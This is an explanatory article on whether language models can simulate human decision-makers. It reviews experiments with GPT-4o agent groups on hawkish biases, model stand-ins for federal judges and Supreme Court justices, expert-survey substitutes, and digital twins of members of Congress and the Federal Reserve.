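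More recent models can come closer to the size of human biases, as GPT-5.2 did in Hoq and Weninger's April 2026 experiment with headlines, though the evidence is thin. The paper also measured how much the credibility label moved ratings in 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. The correlation with people was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for Gemma 2 and 0.72 for Llama 3.2. A model can score well on this measure and still get the size of a bias wrong. Gemma scored about the same as GPT-5.2 but showed only about a third of the human preference for one's own side, and Llama's score was fairly high even though the label affected its ratings far more than it affected people's.

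Model size probably matters too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* reports that a small version of Alibaba's Qwen reproduced three of nine business-decision experiments, while a version about ten times larger reproduced seven. Nearly all of the 11 models failed to reproduce at least one experiment, most often one about how waiting time affects purchases.

Reproducing human results on news headlines and business decisions is weak evidence that a model can do the same for foreign policy. The blog post *Validating language models as study participants* criticises researchers who reproduce some human results and then argue that a model can approximate behaviour across the whole domain. Researchers need to test foreign policy decisions separately, preferably with groups, since few leaders make decisions about war entirely alone.

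### Three biases that favour hawks

Testing whether models share people's biases requires a human experiment to repeat with models. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) studied three biases that can make conflict more likely.

One of these biases is a greater willingness to gamble when a choice appears to be about losses. In one scenario, an epidemic threatens 600 people. One version says that Policy A saves 200 of them for certain, while Policy B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same outcomes as deaths, saying that 400 people die under Policy A. Both policies save 200 people on average, but people choose the gamble more often when the text counts deaths. A leader who is losing a war may gamble in the same way. Kertzer applied the idea to Russia's invasion of Ukraine,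 suggesting that Putin might accept riskier military action because the war had gone worse than expected.

Another bias is the intentionality bias, the tendency to read hostile intent into an event that may have been an accident. Participants read about a sinking with an unclear cause, which killed people in some versions, and judged how likely it was that an adversary had acted deliberately. They thought deliberate action was more likely when people died, although deaths are poor evidence of intent because accidents kill people too.

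The remaining bias, reactive devaluation, leads people to discount a proposal because an adversary made it. Participants judged a trade proposal with mutual tariff cuts, protection for intellectual property, currency adjustments and a United Nations watchdog. Only the proposal's stated author changed between versions, and in one version it was China.

The experimenters had 760 people decide alone. Another 1,658 people deliberated as equals in 406 groups, and 1,555 were in 365 groups where one member led and made the final decision after hearing from the others. The groups had about four members each and talked in online chat rooms.

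Kertzer and colleagues found that groups, with or without a leader, were just as susceptible to the biases as individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more prone to internal disagreement. Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022) quotes Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, as saying that the work challenges the idea that groups are a cure for bad decisions.

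However, groups differ from individuals in some ways. Zhu and colleagues cite a later experiment by Wayne, Kertzer and others in which groups judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and revised that judgement less when given new information. A model of a security council would have to reproduce these differences too.

### One agent for every participant

In their November 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues repeated the three experiments with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They built each persona prompt from a real participant's survey answers on topics such as age, party, religion, personality and attitude to risk. The prompt presented these answers as an interview transcript and added a short description of the person's worldview.

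To simulate the groups, the researchers created a separate GPT-4o agent for each participant. This avoids a weakness of Lamparth and colleagues' Taiwan Strait game, in which one model wrote the lines for a whole team. Each simulated group matched a real group in size, roles and scenario version. But the researchers drew the personas independently of the group lists, so an agent did not necessarily have the traits of the person it replaced. The comparison can therefore show whether model groups behave like human groups in general, but not whether the model can predict how a particular group will behave from who is in it.

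In each round of discussion, all agents read the same chat history. Each then wrote a message or passed, without seeing what the others were writing, as when several people type at once in a chat room. The messages appeared at the start of the next round. A coordinating program ended the discussion when the agents reached a consensus or signalled that they had finished.

Each agent then privately gave its own answer and a reason. The researchers used the median answer as a peer group's decision and the leader's answer as the decision of a group with a leader. They estimated the cost of running all 771 groups through the three experiments at about 980 dollars, enough to pay a human group for only a few hours.

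### Three matches out of three, and four out of six

Zhu and colleagues classed each bias as a significant effect in one direction, a significant effect in the other, or no significant effect. When GPT-4o simulated individuals with personas, its results fell in the same class as people's for all three biases. Like people, it gambled more when outcomes were stated as numbers of deaths and inferred more hostile intent when the sinking was deadly. The third match was the lack of a significant effect, since neither people nor the model showed a significant tendency to discount the adversary's proposal. Without personas, GPT-4o did discount the proposal, so it matched people on only two biases.

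The perfect score slightly overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best of four prompts. The prompt without a persona matched two of the three classes, the prompt with only the interview matched one, and the prompt that added an instruction to reason step by step matched two. Zhu and colleagues state that they selected the winning prompt partly for its score on these same tasks. Together, the four prompts matched 8 of 12 classes, so anyone who uses the winner to study a fourth bias should probably expect a success rate nearer two-thirds than 100 per cent.

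The personas also brought the amount of variation in GPT-4o's answers closer to people's for loss framing and hostile intent, with hardly any change for the adversary's proposal. But answers can vary as much as people's and still fall on the wrong part of the scale. The researchers also measured how far the model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match the human distribution. With personas, this distance fell from 0.256 to 0.102 for loss framing, but rose from 0.078 to 0.178 for hostile intent and from 0.249 to 0.291 for the adversary's proposal.

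The groups were a harder test. They allow six comparisons, because there are three biases and two kinds of group:

| Bias | Kind of group | Same direction? | Same class? | Significant difference in size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss framing | Peers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss framing | With a leader | Yes | Yes | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Hostile intent | Peers | Yes | No | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Hostile intent | With a leader | Yes | Yes | No |
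| Adversary's proposal | Peers | Yes | Yes | Yes (p = 0.040) |
| Adversary's proposal | With a leader | No | No | No (p = 0.089) |

GPT-4o got the direction of the effect right in five of the six comparisons and the class right in four. In three, its effect differed significantly in size from the human one, although the weakest of these differences would not remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests. Only two comparisons, loss framing among peers and hostile intent with a leader, met every criterion.

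In the last row, the model's effect was significant and in the opposite direction to the human estimate, but the test found no significant difference between the two because the estimates are too imprecise.

Getting five directions out of six right is also less impressive than it sounds. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11 per cent of the time, and a student who had read about the three biases would hardly need to guess. GPT-4o's training data almost certainly included descriptions of them. The epidemic problem, from a 1981 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is one of the most famous in psychology, and loss framing is the bias on which the model matched the human class in every setting. The results of Kertzer and colleagues had been public for two years when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

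Leakage does not explain everything, though. Human peer groups saw significantly more hostile intent after deaths, but GPT-4o's peer groups did not. A model that only repeated the literature would have reproduced the human result.

The transcripts suggest this happened because the agents treated the scenario's phrase "without further information" as an instruction to withhold judgement. In one peer group that had read about deaths, all five agents began by stressing uncertainty and raising the possibility of mechanical failure. They then discussed intelligence gathering and coordination with allies. Most finally called hostile intent "somewhat unlikely" or "unlikely", and one refused to choose a probability. Many readers would call that better reasoning than the human participants', but a planner who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the other side will stay calm after a deadly accident.

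The model study does not establish whether discussion changed the biases, the main question for Kertzer and colleagues. It compares people with GPT-4o within each setting but does not test whether GPT-4o's biases differed between settings. GPT-4o showed a significant intentionality bias alone but not among peers, so discussion may have weakened the bias. However, two results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold and still differ little. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test of the change is needed.

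### Ninety-one matches out of 108

A planner might want to know whether hawks react more strongly than doves to deaths at sea, or whether older people are less sensitive to the wording of losses. An average effect doesn't show these differences. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran 108 tests on the individual experiments to see whether a given personal trait changed the effect of a given scenario. The results for people and GPT-4o fell into the same class in 91 of the tests (84.3 per cent).

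Every one of those matches was a shared null, as the full results show:

| | Model: significant | Model: not significant |
|---|---|---|
| **People: significant** | 0 | 6 |
| **People: not significant** | 11 | 91 |

Across the 108 tests, GPT-4o missed all six significant differences that people showed and produced eleven that people did not. Answering "no difference" every time would have matched people in 102 tests, or 94.4 per cent, which is ten points better than GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o is about −0.08, slightly worse than the agreement expected by chance.

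The missing overlap is only weak evidence that GPT-4o cannot predict which people are more sensitive, because the human results may contain little to predict. With 108 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, five or six significant results would be expected by chance even if no trait mattered, and people showed exactly six. If those six and GPT-4o's eleven were scattered at random among the tests, they would fail to overlap about half the time. The 84.3 per cent agreement is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o can predict who is more sensitive.

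A better test would start from traits that change people's reactions strongly and repeatedly, and would ask how many of those the model finds.

A related check of whether traits predicted people's answers, regardless of which version of a scenario they had read, gave 70.6 per cent. This is not necessarily a worse result than 84.3 per cent, because the two figures come from different sets of tests with different proportions of null results.

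### Disagreement inside the groups

A group of models can reach the same decision as a group of people through a different discussion, so Zhu and colleagues measured how much the members' final answers differed. They used the variance within each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. A unanimous group has a variance of 0. On the epidemic question, which has only two answers, a group of five that splits four to one has a variance of 0.2.

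| Task | Kind of group | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss framing | Peers | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Loss framing | With a leader | 0.142 | 0.178 |
| Hostile intent | Peers | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Hostile intent | With a leader | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Adversary's proposal | Peers | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Adversary's proposal | With a leader | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The model groups disagreed more than people did on the epidemic task and less on the other two. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each of the six gaps excludes zero. So the agents were not uniformly agreeable, unlike the simulated players in Lamparth's Taiwan Strait game.

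The personas probably explain this. They include a person's attitude to risk, which practically determines the answer to the epidemic question, but they contain much less that helps an agent judge whether a ship sank by accident. In one peer group, four agents chose the safe policy, one of them citing its "conservative and conscientious nature". The fifth, whose persona was comfortable with risk, argued for the gamble over seven rounds, but no agent changed its answer. When the personas gave little guidance, the agents defaulted to the same cautious view, presumably because they were all the same model.

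Leaders in the simulated groups also seldom moved far from their initial view, according to Zhu and colleagues. In a discussion of the Chinese trade proposal, the advisers expressed distrust of China and spent eleven rounds adding verified milestones, American-led oversight and automatic penalties. The leader then supported the proposal more strongly than any adviser, much as it had at the start. The discussion did change the terms of the imagined deal. But if an agent's final answer is nearly always its first one, running a council takes more computation than asking the leader alone and adds little to the prediction.

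The figures on disagreement for people and agents are not fully comparable. In the human peer groups, members who thought their group was unanimous reported its decision instead of their own opinion, while the agents always answered for themselves. This may make the human groups look more united than they were, which could account for part of the gap on the epidemic question. On the other tasks, the agents were more united than people, so the same effect would make the difference look smaller.

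The other weakness is missing answers. Zhu and colleagues needed a clear answer from every agent, so they could use only 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of groups. For hostile intent, they kept 133 of 495 pairs. If one agent refused to estimate a probability, they excluded its whole group, so the remaining groups may not be typical.

All these group results come from GPT-4o, which was more than two years old when the paper appeared. Zhu and colleagues chose it partly because an earlier benchmark had found it restrained in foreign policy, making it a cautious choice for detecting hawkish biases. They also tested fourteen models from American and Chinese companies, but only as individuals without personas, so those tests cannot show how a newer model would behave in a group. Even with GPT-4o, removing the persona was enough to produce a bias that the human participants did not show.

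## Do models decide like officials or like lay people?

Researchers have mostly compared language models with members of the public or students, such as the MBA students in Solopova's crisis exercises. Officials with decades of experience in courtrooms, embassies or ministries may decide differently.

### How different are officials?

Officials differ less from ordinary people than most people assume, according to a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) by Joshua Kertzer, who also led the study of hawkish biases. It covered 162 treatment effects from experiments run both on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Only 19 of the effects, or 12 per cent, differed significantly between the two groups after a correction for running many tests. The correlation between the two groups' opinions on foreign policy ranged from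 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after an adjustment for demographic differences. Much of the gap in opinion therefore seems to reflect who becomes an official rather than what the job does to them.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, rechecked the meta-analysis and confirmed its main result, but found that most of the experiments had little effect on either group. Only 28 treatments significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected the elites. Effects differed between the two groups in 7 per cent of cases where neither group reacted and 63 per cent of cases where the elites did.

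The 63 per cent is probably too high. Elite samples are often small, and chance has often exaggerated the effects that reach significance in small samples, which also exaggerates the gap with the public. But the 12 per cent is reassuring mainly about changes that affect neither officials nor the public. Even there, a model can differ from officials, because the models in Cui's collection of experiments often reacted when people did not.

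Elites and ordinary people differ on some important subjects. Guntermann and Lenz single out a study of political violence in which ordinary people expected voters to punish candidates who supported it, while elites thought that supporting it might, if anything, help those candidates.

There is also evidence that knowledge and office change judgement. *The Expertise Paradox* suggests that representatives may be less able to act on voters' wishes in policy areas they know well, and in one of its experiments, making people feel expert raised their self-confidence. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public, and found that the elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A model that has learned the actual poll results might avoid this mistake, which would make it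 a worse stand-in for an official who worries about public opinion.

By contrast, Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and the public and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Officials probably share most ordinary motives and biases, and differ mainly where their work has given them habits or beliefs that other people lack. A good test of a stand-in would therefore use a task that officials do for a living and compare the model with both professionals and beginners.

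### Thirty-one judges and a war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran such a test on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 students. Each participant played an appeals judge at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and decided whether to uphold the conviction of a military leader who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether knowingly helping that army was enough for a conviction, or whether the help had to be specifically directed at its crimes.

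Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character, which makes four versions of the case. Each participant received one of two real earlier decisions by the same tribunal. One held that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction, and the other held that it is required, which supports reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither precedent was binding, but a judge may properly follow one, whereas the defendant's character should not affect the answer to the legal question.

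Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o each version 25 times. The differences they report between the groups imply these rates of upholding the conviction:

| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
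| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the students upheld the conviction less often when the precedent was against it, and whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference to either. The judges upheld the conviction much more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, but precedent had no significant effect on them.

The top row shows how an answer can follow the rules more closely yet match the judges' decisions less well. The remorseful defendant's appeal failed in all 25 of GPT-4o's runs, but it succeeded with 60 per cent of the judges. GPT-4o's answer was legally correct by the formal standard, but a lawyer who relied on it as a forecast would have given up an appeal with better than even odds.

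The average gap between GPT-4o's rates and the judges' is 21 percentage points. Upholding every conviction would give a gap of about 22 points, so GPT-4o's legal skill added almost nothing to its accuracy as a stand-in.

The human data are limited, however. The percentages imply that the 40 per cent is 4 judges out of 10, and nearly all the effect of sympathy comes from the top two rows. The judges also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent was against it. Posner and Saran call this an anomaly, and it may well be due to chance.

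GPT-4o resembled the students in its verdicts but not in its reasons. The students discussed the effects of a ruling on future behaviour in 63 per cent of their short written explanations, the judges in 16 per cent and GPT-4o in none. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges.

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o cannot be a better judge than professional judges, since that would imply that law students are better judges too. This doesn't follow, because students may be better at applying a precedent to a written case and worse at everything else a judge does. Someone who only wants to predict judges' decisions doesn't need to settle this argument.

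### Telling the model how judges behave

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, it mentioned the defendant's good works in its explanations but dismissed them as irrelevant. When they asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges, it forecast 18 votes to uphold in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so it missed the effect of sympathy. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the formal rules. In the version with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction every time, but it added remarks about the social value of the rule.

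Asking GPT-4o to evaluate the verdict as a legal scholar did make the defendant's character affect its answers. Posner and Saran count this as a step toward deciding like the judges, but they also report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of how the judges leaned.

Newer models did no better overall. Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times with different models and settings, and 12 of the reruns came out closer to the students than to the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was closer to the students but still 33 points from them on average. It was about 60 points from the judges, nearly three times GPT-4o's distance. A model that always followed the precedent would be about 58 points from the judges, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time.

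The two exceptions both came from GPT-4.1. With the usual amount of randomness in its answers, it was 7 points from the judges, the closest of any model, and it favoured the sympathetic defendant as they had. With slightly less randomness, it was 25 points away, showed no effect of sympathy and tended to decide against the precedent. The match with the judges was probably luck, since it disappeared after such a small change in the settings.

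### A car accident and a damages cap

Critics pointed out that a war crimes appeal is an unusual case for an American judge, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment about a car accident that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger has suffered severe injuries, and a court has set the damages for pain and similar harms at $750,000. Under Nebraska law the driver owes the full amount, while Kansas law, as the experiment presented it, caps it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

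Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident. They also varied the accident's location and whether the driver or the passenger deserved more sympathy.

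The judges followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it in every run. This time sympathy had no significant effect on the judges, so the war crimes result does not show that judges favour likeable people in general. The cap seems to have influenced them instead. The law required the cap in 46 per cent of the judges' cases, but only 31 per cent applied it. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, and note that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps.

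It is debatable whether the judges made mistakes. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to weigh, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always favors the parties' home state. If they are right, many of the judges' "errors" were a legitimate use of discretion. GPT-5 and the judges would then differ less in how well they followed the law, but GPT-5 would be no better as a stand-in, because judges who read the same papers reached different decisions, while GPT-5 reached the same decision in all 25 runs of each version.

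Two less capable models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, each followed the law 50 per cent of the time, almost exactly the judges' rate, but GPT-4.1 differed from the judges in which laws it followed. It always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the law of the parties' home state. The judges followed the rule more often than the standard, by about 32 percentage points, so an analyst who used GPT-4.1 to find out whether firm rules restrain judges would have reached the opposite conclusion.

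GPT-5 probably didn't get its perfect score by recalling the published study. When Posner and Saran showed it the materials and asked for their source, it could not name the study and sometimes confidently credited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

Neither experiment shows how judges behave on the bench, where they have clerks, colleagues and more than an hour. More time might bring their decisions closer to the formal law. It would probably do less to reduce a dislike of damage caps, which judges have also shown in real cases.

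### Justices and models on one scale

A court's decisions also depend on how much its members differ from one another. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models with US Supreme Court justices across 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026. They told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, described the case, and had it choose one side or neither. For 1,444 of the cases, they also had the justices' individual votes.

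They then estimated a position for every justice and model on a single line, from who voted with whom. In this kind of model, the probability that voter *i* takes a given side in case *j* rises with

β_j θ_i − α_j

where θ_i is the voter's position, α_j sets the point at which the case divides voters, and β_j measures how sharply it divides them. A unanimous case tells us almost nothing about anyone's position, while one that splits the court down the middle tells us a lot. The researchers fixed the direction of the line by placing Antonin Scalia at the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the liberal end.

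The published scale shows 15 justices and 32 models. Every model falls to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, the court's moderate conservatives, and far from Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. The models range from near the centre to beyond Ketanji Brown Jackson at the liberal end. They cluster more tightly when the researchers simply count how often each model agreed with the justices, since most models agreed about equally often with justices appointed by either party.

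A court of nine different models would therefore lack a conservative wing, and would probably misjudge which cases split the real court. But the prompt asked for a generic judge, so models might still be able to play a conservative one if told to. Recall may also explain some of the clustering, since many of these decisions are famous and models that remembered the outcomes would resemble one another for that reason alone.

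The same paper shows that a model's politics in one role are a poor guide to its politics in another, so an auditor can't tell from a voter survey how a model will rule as a justice. Aldahoul and colleagues also had the models answer policy questions as ordinary US voters, and every model's answers placed it on the Democratic side. GLM 5 Turbo was among the models nearest the centre when it played a justice and among the most liberal when it played a voter. The two scales are built from different questions, however, so positions on them are not directly comparable.

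### Standing in for an expert survey

Models have done much better when asked what officials think of public institutions. Political scientists often ask federal executives how liberal or conservative each government agency is. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) began mass layoffs across the US government, and researchers wanted to know whether it had targeted agencies with a liberal reputation. By then it was too late for a fair survey, because everyone knew which agencies had lost staff.

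Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, used three models released before the layoffs. Each one compared every possible pair of 123 agencies, 7,503 pairs in all, and chose the agency that people perceive as more liberal. Wu turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like a chess rating. If agency *i* has the score λ_i and agency *j* the score λ_j, then

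log(P(*i* chosen) / P(*j* chosen)) = λ_i − λ_j

The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with those from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. Both sets of scores predicted which agencies had layoffs.

The models did succeed at summarising the agencies' reputations. Newspapers discuss whether the Environmental Protection Agency is liberal, so a well-informed reader would probably rank the agencies much as the executives did. Without a comparison group of ordinary people, we cannot tell from the high correlations whether the models captured anything specific to officials. Wu does not claim that they did, and the paper's stated aim is to recover shared perceptions, not to simulate individual experts.

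Wu also sets two conditions for using a model in this way. There must be a good theoretical reason to think the quantity matters, and a survey must be impossible now but have been possible before the event. If nobody could have surveyed the group even then, the training data probably contain too little about its views. The second condition would rule out the inner circle of a closed foreign government, the group for which an intelligence agency would most like a substitute.

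### Why the textbook answer?

Posner and Saran suspect that models learn the official account of judging, repeated by judges, textbooks and civics lessons, in which judges only apply the law. The war crimes experiment shows how the written record could mislead a model. Sympathy apparently changed the judges' decisions, but none of their explanations mentioned it. A model trained on many such explanations would get plenty of text about precedent but none about the effect of a likeable defendant.

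The same could be true of other officials, since ministries publish plenty of doctrine and legal justification but rarely their private arguments. This public record makes officials look more principled than they are. Panda and Reddie explain nuclear escalation by a similar imbalance, except that in their case the record makes leaders look more aggressive than they are.

This is still a hypothesis, since neither of the papers on judges tests it. Posner and Saran mention another possible cause, that developers train models to respect the rule of law. Ability must matter as well. In the car accident case, models of roughly the same generation followed the law between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, and their training texts surely did not differ that much. The strongest models may simply be better at finding the formally correct answer in a large set of legal documents, which is what developers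 want from them.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by running the judges' experiments on a model before and after its developer trains it to follow instructions. Aldahoul and colleagues did this with the policy questions for voters. Before that training, three models were near the political centre or moderately left of it. All three moved toward the position of strong Democrats afterwards, so the text alone had not produced their politics. If a model also ignored the defendant's remorse before the training, the official story would be the more likely cause. If it favoured the remorseful defendant, as the judges did, the training probably removed a human tendency that the model had learned from the text.

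## Can a model predict what one named official will do?

A model could decide like a typical judge and still be wrong about a particular one, because judges who read the same papers often reach different verdicts. Investors and intelligence analysts usually care about particular people, such as the chair of a central bank or the president of a rival state. To predict what such a person will do, they need a digital twin, a model of that one individual. The CIA's virtual leaders are presumably meant to be digital twins. Researchers have built twins of thousands of ordinary people, as well as members of the US Congress and the officials who set US interest rates. There are fewer tests of the officials' twins, and the results are harder to interpret.

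### How to build a twin

The model's builders first need records of the person. A volunteer can sit for interviews and fill in questionnaires, but the records of an official are mostly speeches, testimony, social media posts and past votes.

In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built twins of 17 of the 19 participants in the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate. They collected 883 public documents and used a language model to reduce them to 24,333 short statements of individual members' positions, for example that inflation should stay near 2 per cent. Another program turned each statement into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, so that statements with similar meanings have similar numbers.

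When someone asks the twin a question, the program turns the question into numbers too and retrieves the few statements by that member whose numbers are closest to the question's. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, then answers using a persona prompt that contains those statements and a short biography. The model is the same for all 17 members, and only the prompt text differs.

Retrieval made the twins much easier to tell apart. When a twin was given only the member's biography, a classifier identified the member from an answer 13 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. With three retrieved statements, the figure rose to 48 per cent.

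If the records are short enough, the builders can skip retrieval and put everything in the prompt. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It predicted 75.2 per cent of a new person's answers to the General Social Survey, compared with 72.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with a prompt alone. But this method needs answers to the same questions from many other people, and there have been too few presidents to provide them.

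The last step turns the twin's words into a prediction. The simplest way is to ask the twin what it would choose. Helm and Dassori instead measured whether its answers were closer in meaning to hawkish or dovish statements. Hawkish statements favour higher interest rates to control inflation, while dovish ones favour lower rates to support jobs.

### Eighty-five per cent of what?

The benchmark comes from "twins" of ordinary people, which are models built to imitate particular individuals, because researchers can ask a volunteer the same question twice. Suppose people repeat their own answers 80 per cent of the time and a model matches 68 per cent of those answers. Researchers usually divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat themselves, which gives a score of 85 per cent (0.68 / 0.80) even though the model gets nearly a third of the answers wrong.

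The original 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues reported a score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported 88 per cent for simulated twins of 2,058 Americans, who had each spent almost two and a half hours answering some 500 questions. The twins matched 71.72 per cent of the answers to questions the researchers had held back, while the people matched 81.72 per cent of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 88 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 59.17 per cent, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses, and the same division raises that to 72 per cent. The twins covered about 56 per cent of the distance between random guessing and the people's consistency with their own answers.

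These are the same twins that did poorly when Peng and colleagues tested them on new studies. Cutting a twin's records from 500 answers to 14 demographic facts lowered its accuracy by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The full records helped somewhat more with ranking people. Without them, the average correlation between people and their twins fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

The revised study by Park and colleagues is more encouraging about opinions, because full records did improve the twins' survey answers. Even a random fifth of the two-hour interview transcript gave most of the benefit. But the improvement disappeared in economic games with money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with interviews and surveys missed a person's choice by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from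 their earlier ones by 0.21.

Other twins failed in a similar way. In one of Toubia's questions, a flu kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 per cent of the twins did. This matters for officials because their records are mostly stated opinions, while people who want a twin of an official usually want to predict a choice with consequences.

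### What convincing tweets show about votes

In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from a database of over three million posts by members of Congress. They gave Llama 3, a small Meta model from 2024, the first 20 characters of a real tweet and asked it to write the whole tweet as the member. The prompt also included whichever of the member's older tweets was most similar to the real one. They then tested whether a classifier could tell 100 generated tweets from 100 real ones.

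For 16 of the 100 members tested, the classifier was no better at telling the twin's tweets from the member's than at separating two sets of the member's own tweets. The twins of most other members were easier to detect, although the older tweets made twins much harder to detect. For at least one member, 95 of the model's 100 responses were refusals that the researchers had to discard, but for the typical member they discarded none.

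A model can copy a politician's style without being able to predict their votes, so the researchers tested votes separately, on 13 bills. For each bill, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions, and each member's twin answered them in tweets. The researchers turned the tweets into numbers and used these to place the members on a map, with members whose twins wrote similar tweets close together. They then predicted each member's vote from how that member's nearest neighbours on the map had actually voted on the same bill.

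Median accuracy across the bills was 87 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a map made from the retrieved real tweets alone, so the generated tweets revealed more about votes than the real ones did. But the method requires the votes of most of the member's colleagues, so it fills in missing votes from a roll call that is mostly complete.

On some bills, the twins did worse than the simple party-line rule, which predicts that a member will vote as most of the party does. One was the American Rescue Plan of 2021, a large Democratic spending bill. Helm and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have liked parts of it but voted no out of party loyalty, since it was going to pass anyway. If so, a twin that captured those members' opinions perfectly would have predicted their votes incorrectly.

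On bills where the party-line rule did badly, the twins did better. The researchers used this to estimate which senators might break with their party after the House had voted. For a senator S, the score is

flip score(S) = 1 / (distance on the map from S to the nearest House member of the same party who crossed party lines)

Across four bills, senators with higher scores crossed party lines more often. This is the most interesting result in the study, because it concerns votes that the party-line rule always gets wrong. But the test is small, and it does not compare the score with an obvious alternative, such as how often each senator had crossed before. Two of the bills also date from a Congress that ended over a year before Meta released the model, so the model may have learned how senators voted on them.

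European legislators show a similar pattern. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) had models play individual members and found that national party was the main influence on their votes, as earlier political research had found. The models also leaned toward the centre-left, both in predicting votes and in sticking to a member's position when shown altered debates. Extra information about a member helped, but a model of any party politician still has to predict better than a rule that uses only the party's name.

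### Five simulations of the Federal Reserve

The 12 voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee decide at eight scheduled meetings a year whether to raise, hold or cut interest rates. This gives researchers more comparable decisions than almost any other group of senior officials does.

In an early attempt with language models, *MiniFed*, Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o mini to replay the Fed's eight meetings of 2018. They gave each simulated member a real official's biography and a personality that a language model had written from past speeches and transcripts. The members read the Fed's economic reports, debated and voted, and they reached the real decision in six of the eight meetings. Flipping a coin between raising and holding would match at least six of the decisions about 14 per cent of the time.

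In 2018 the real committee alternated between holding and raising rates, so the rule "do the opposite of last time" predicted every decision correctly. Picking a rule after seeing the answers is unfair, but the Fed's habit of changing rates once a quarter was already well known. The published prompt for the chair, Jerome Powell, in May 2018 also lists the viewpoint "Keep interest rates unchanged", which is what the committee then decided. The model could already describe what car dealers around Cleveland had told the Fed that summer. The researchers told it to forget such things, and its answers then got worse, but a model can answer as if it had forgotten something while still retaining what it learned in training.

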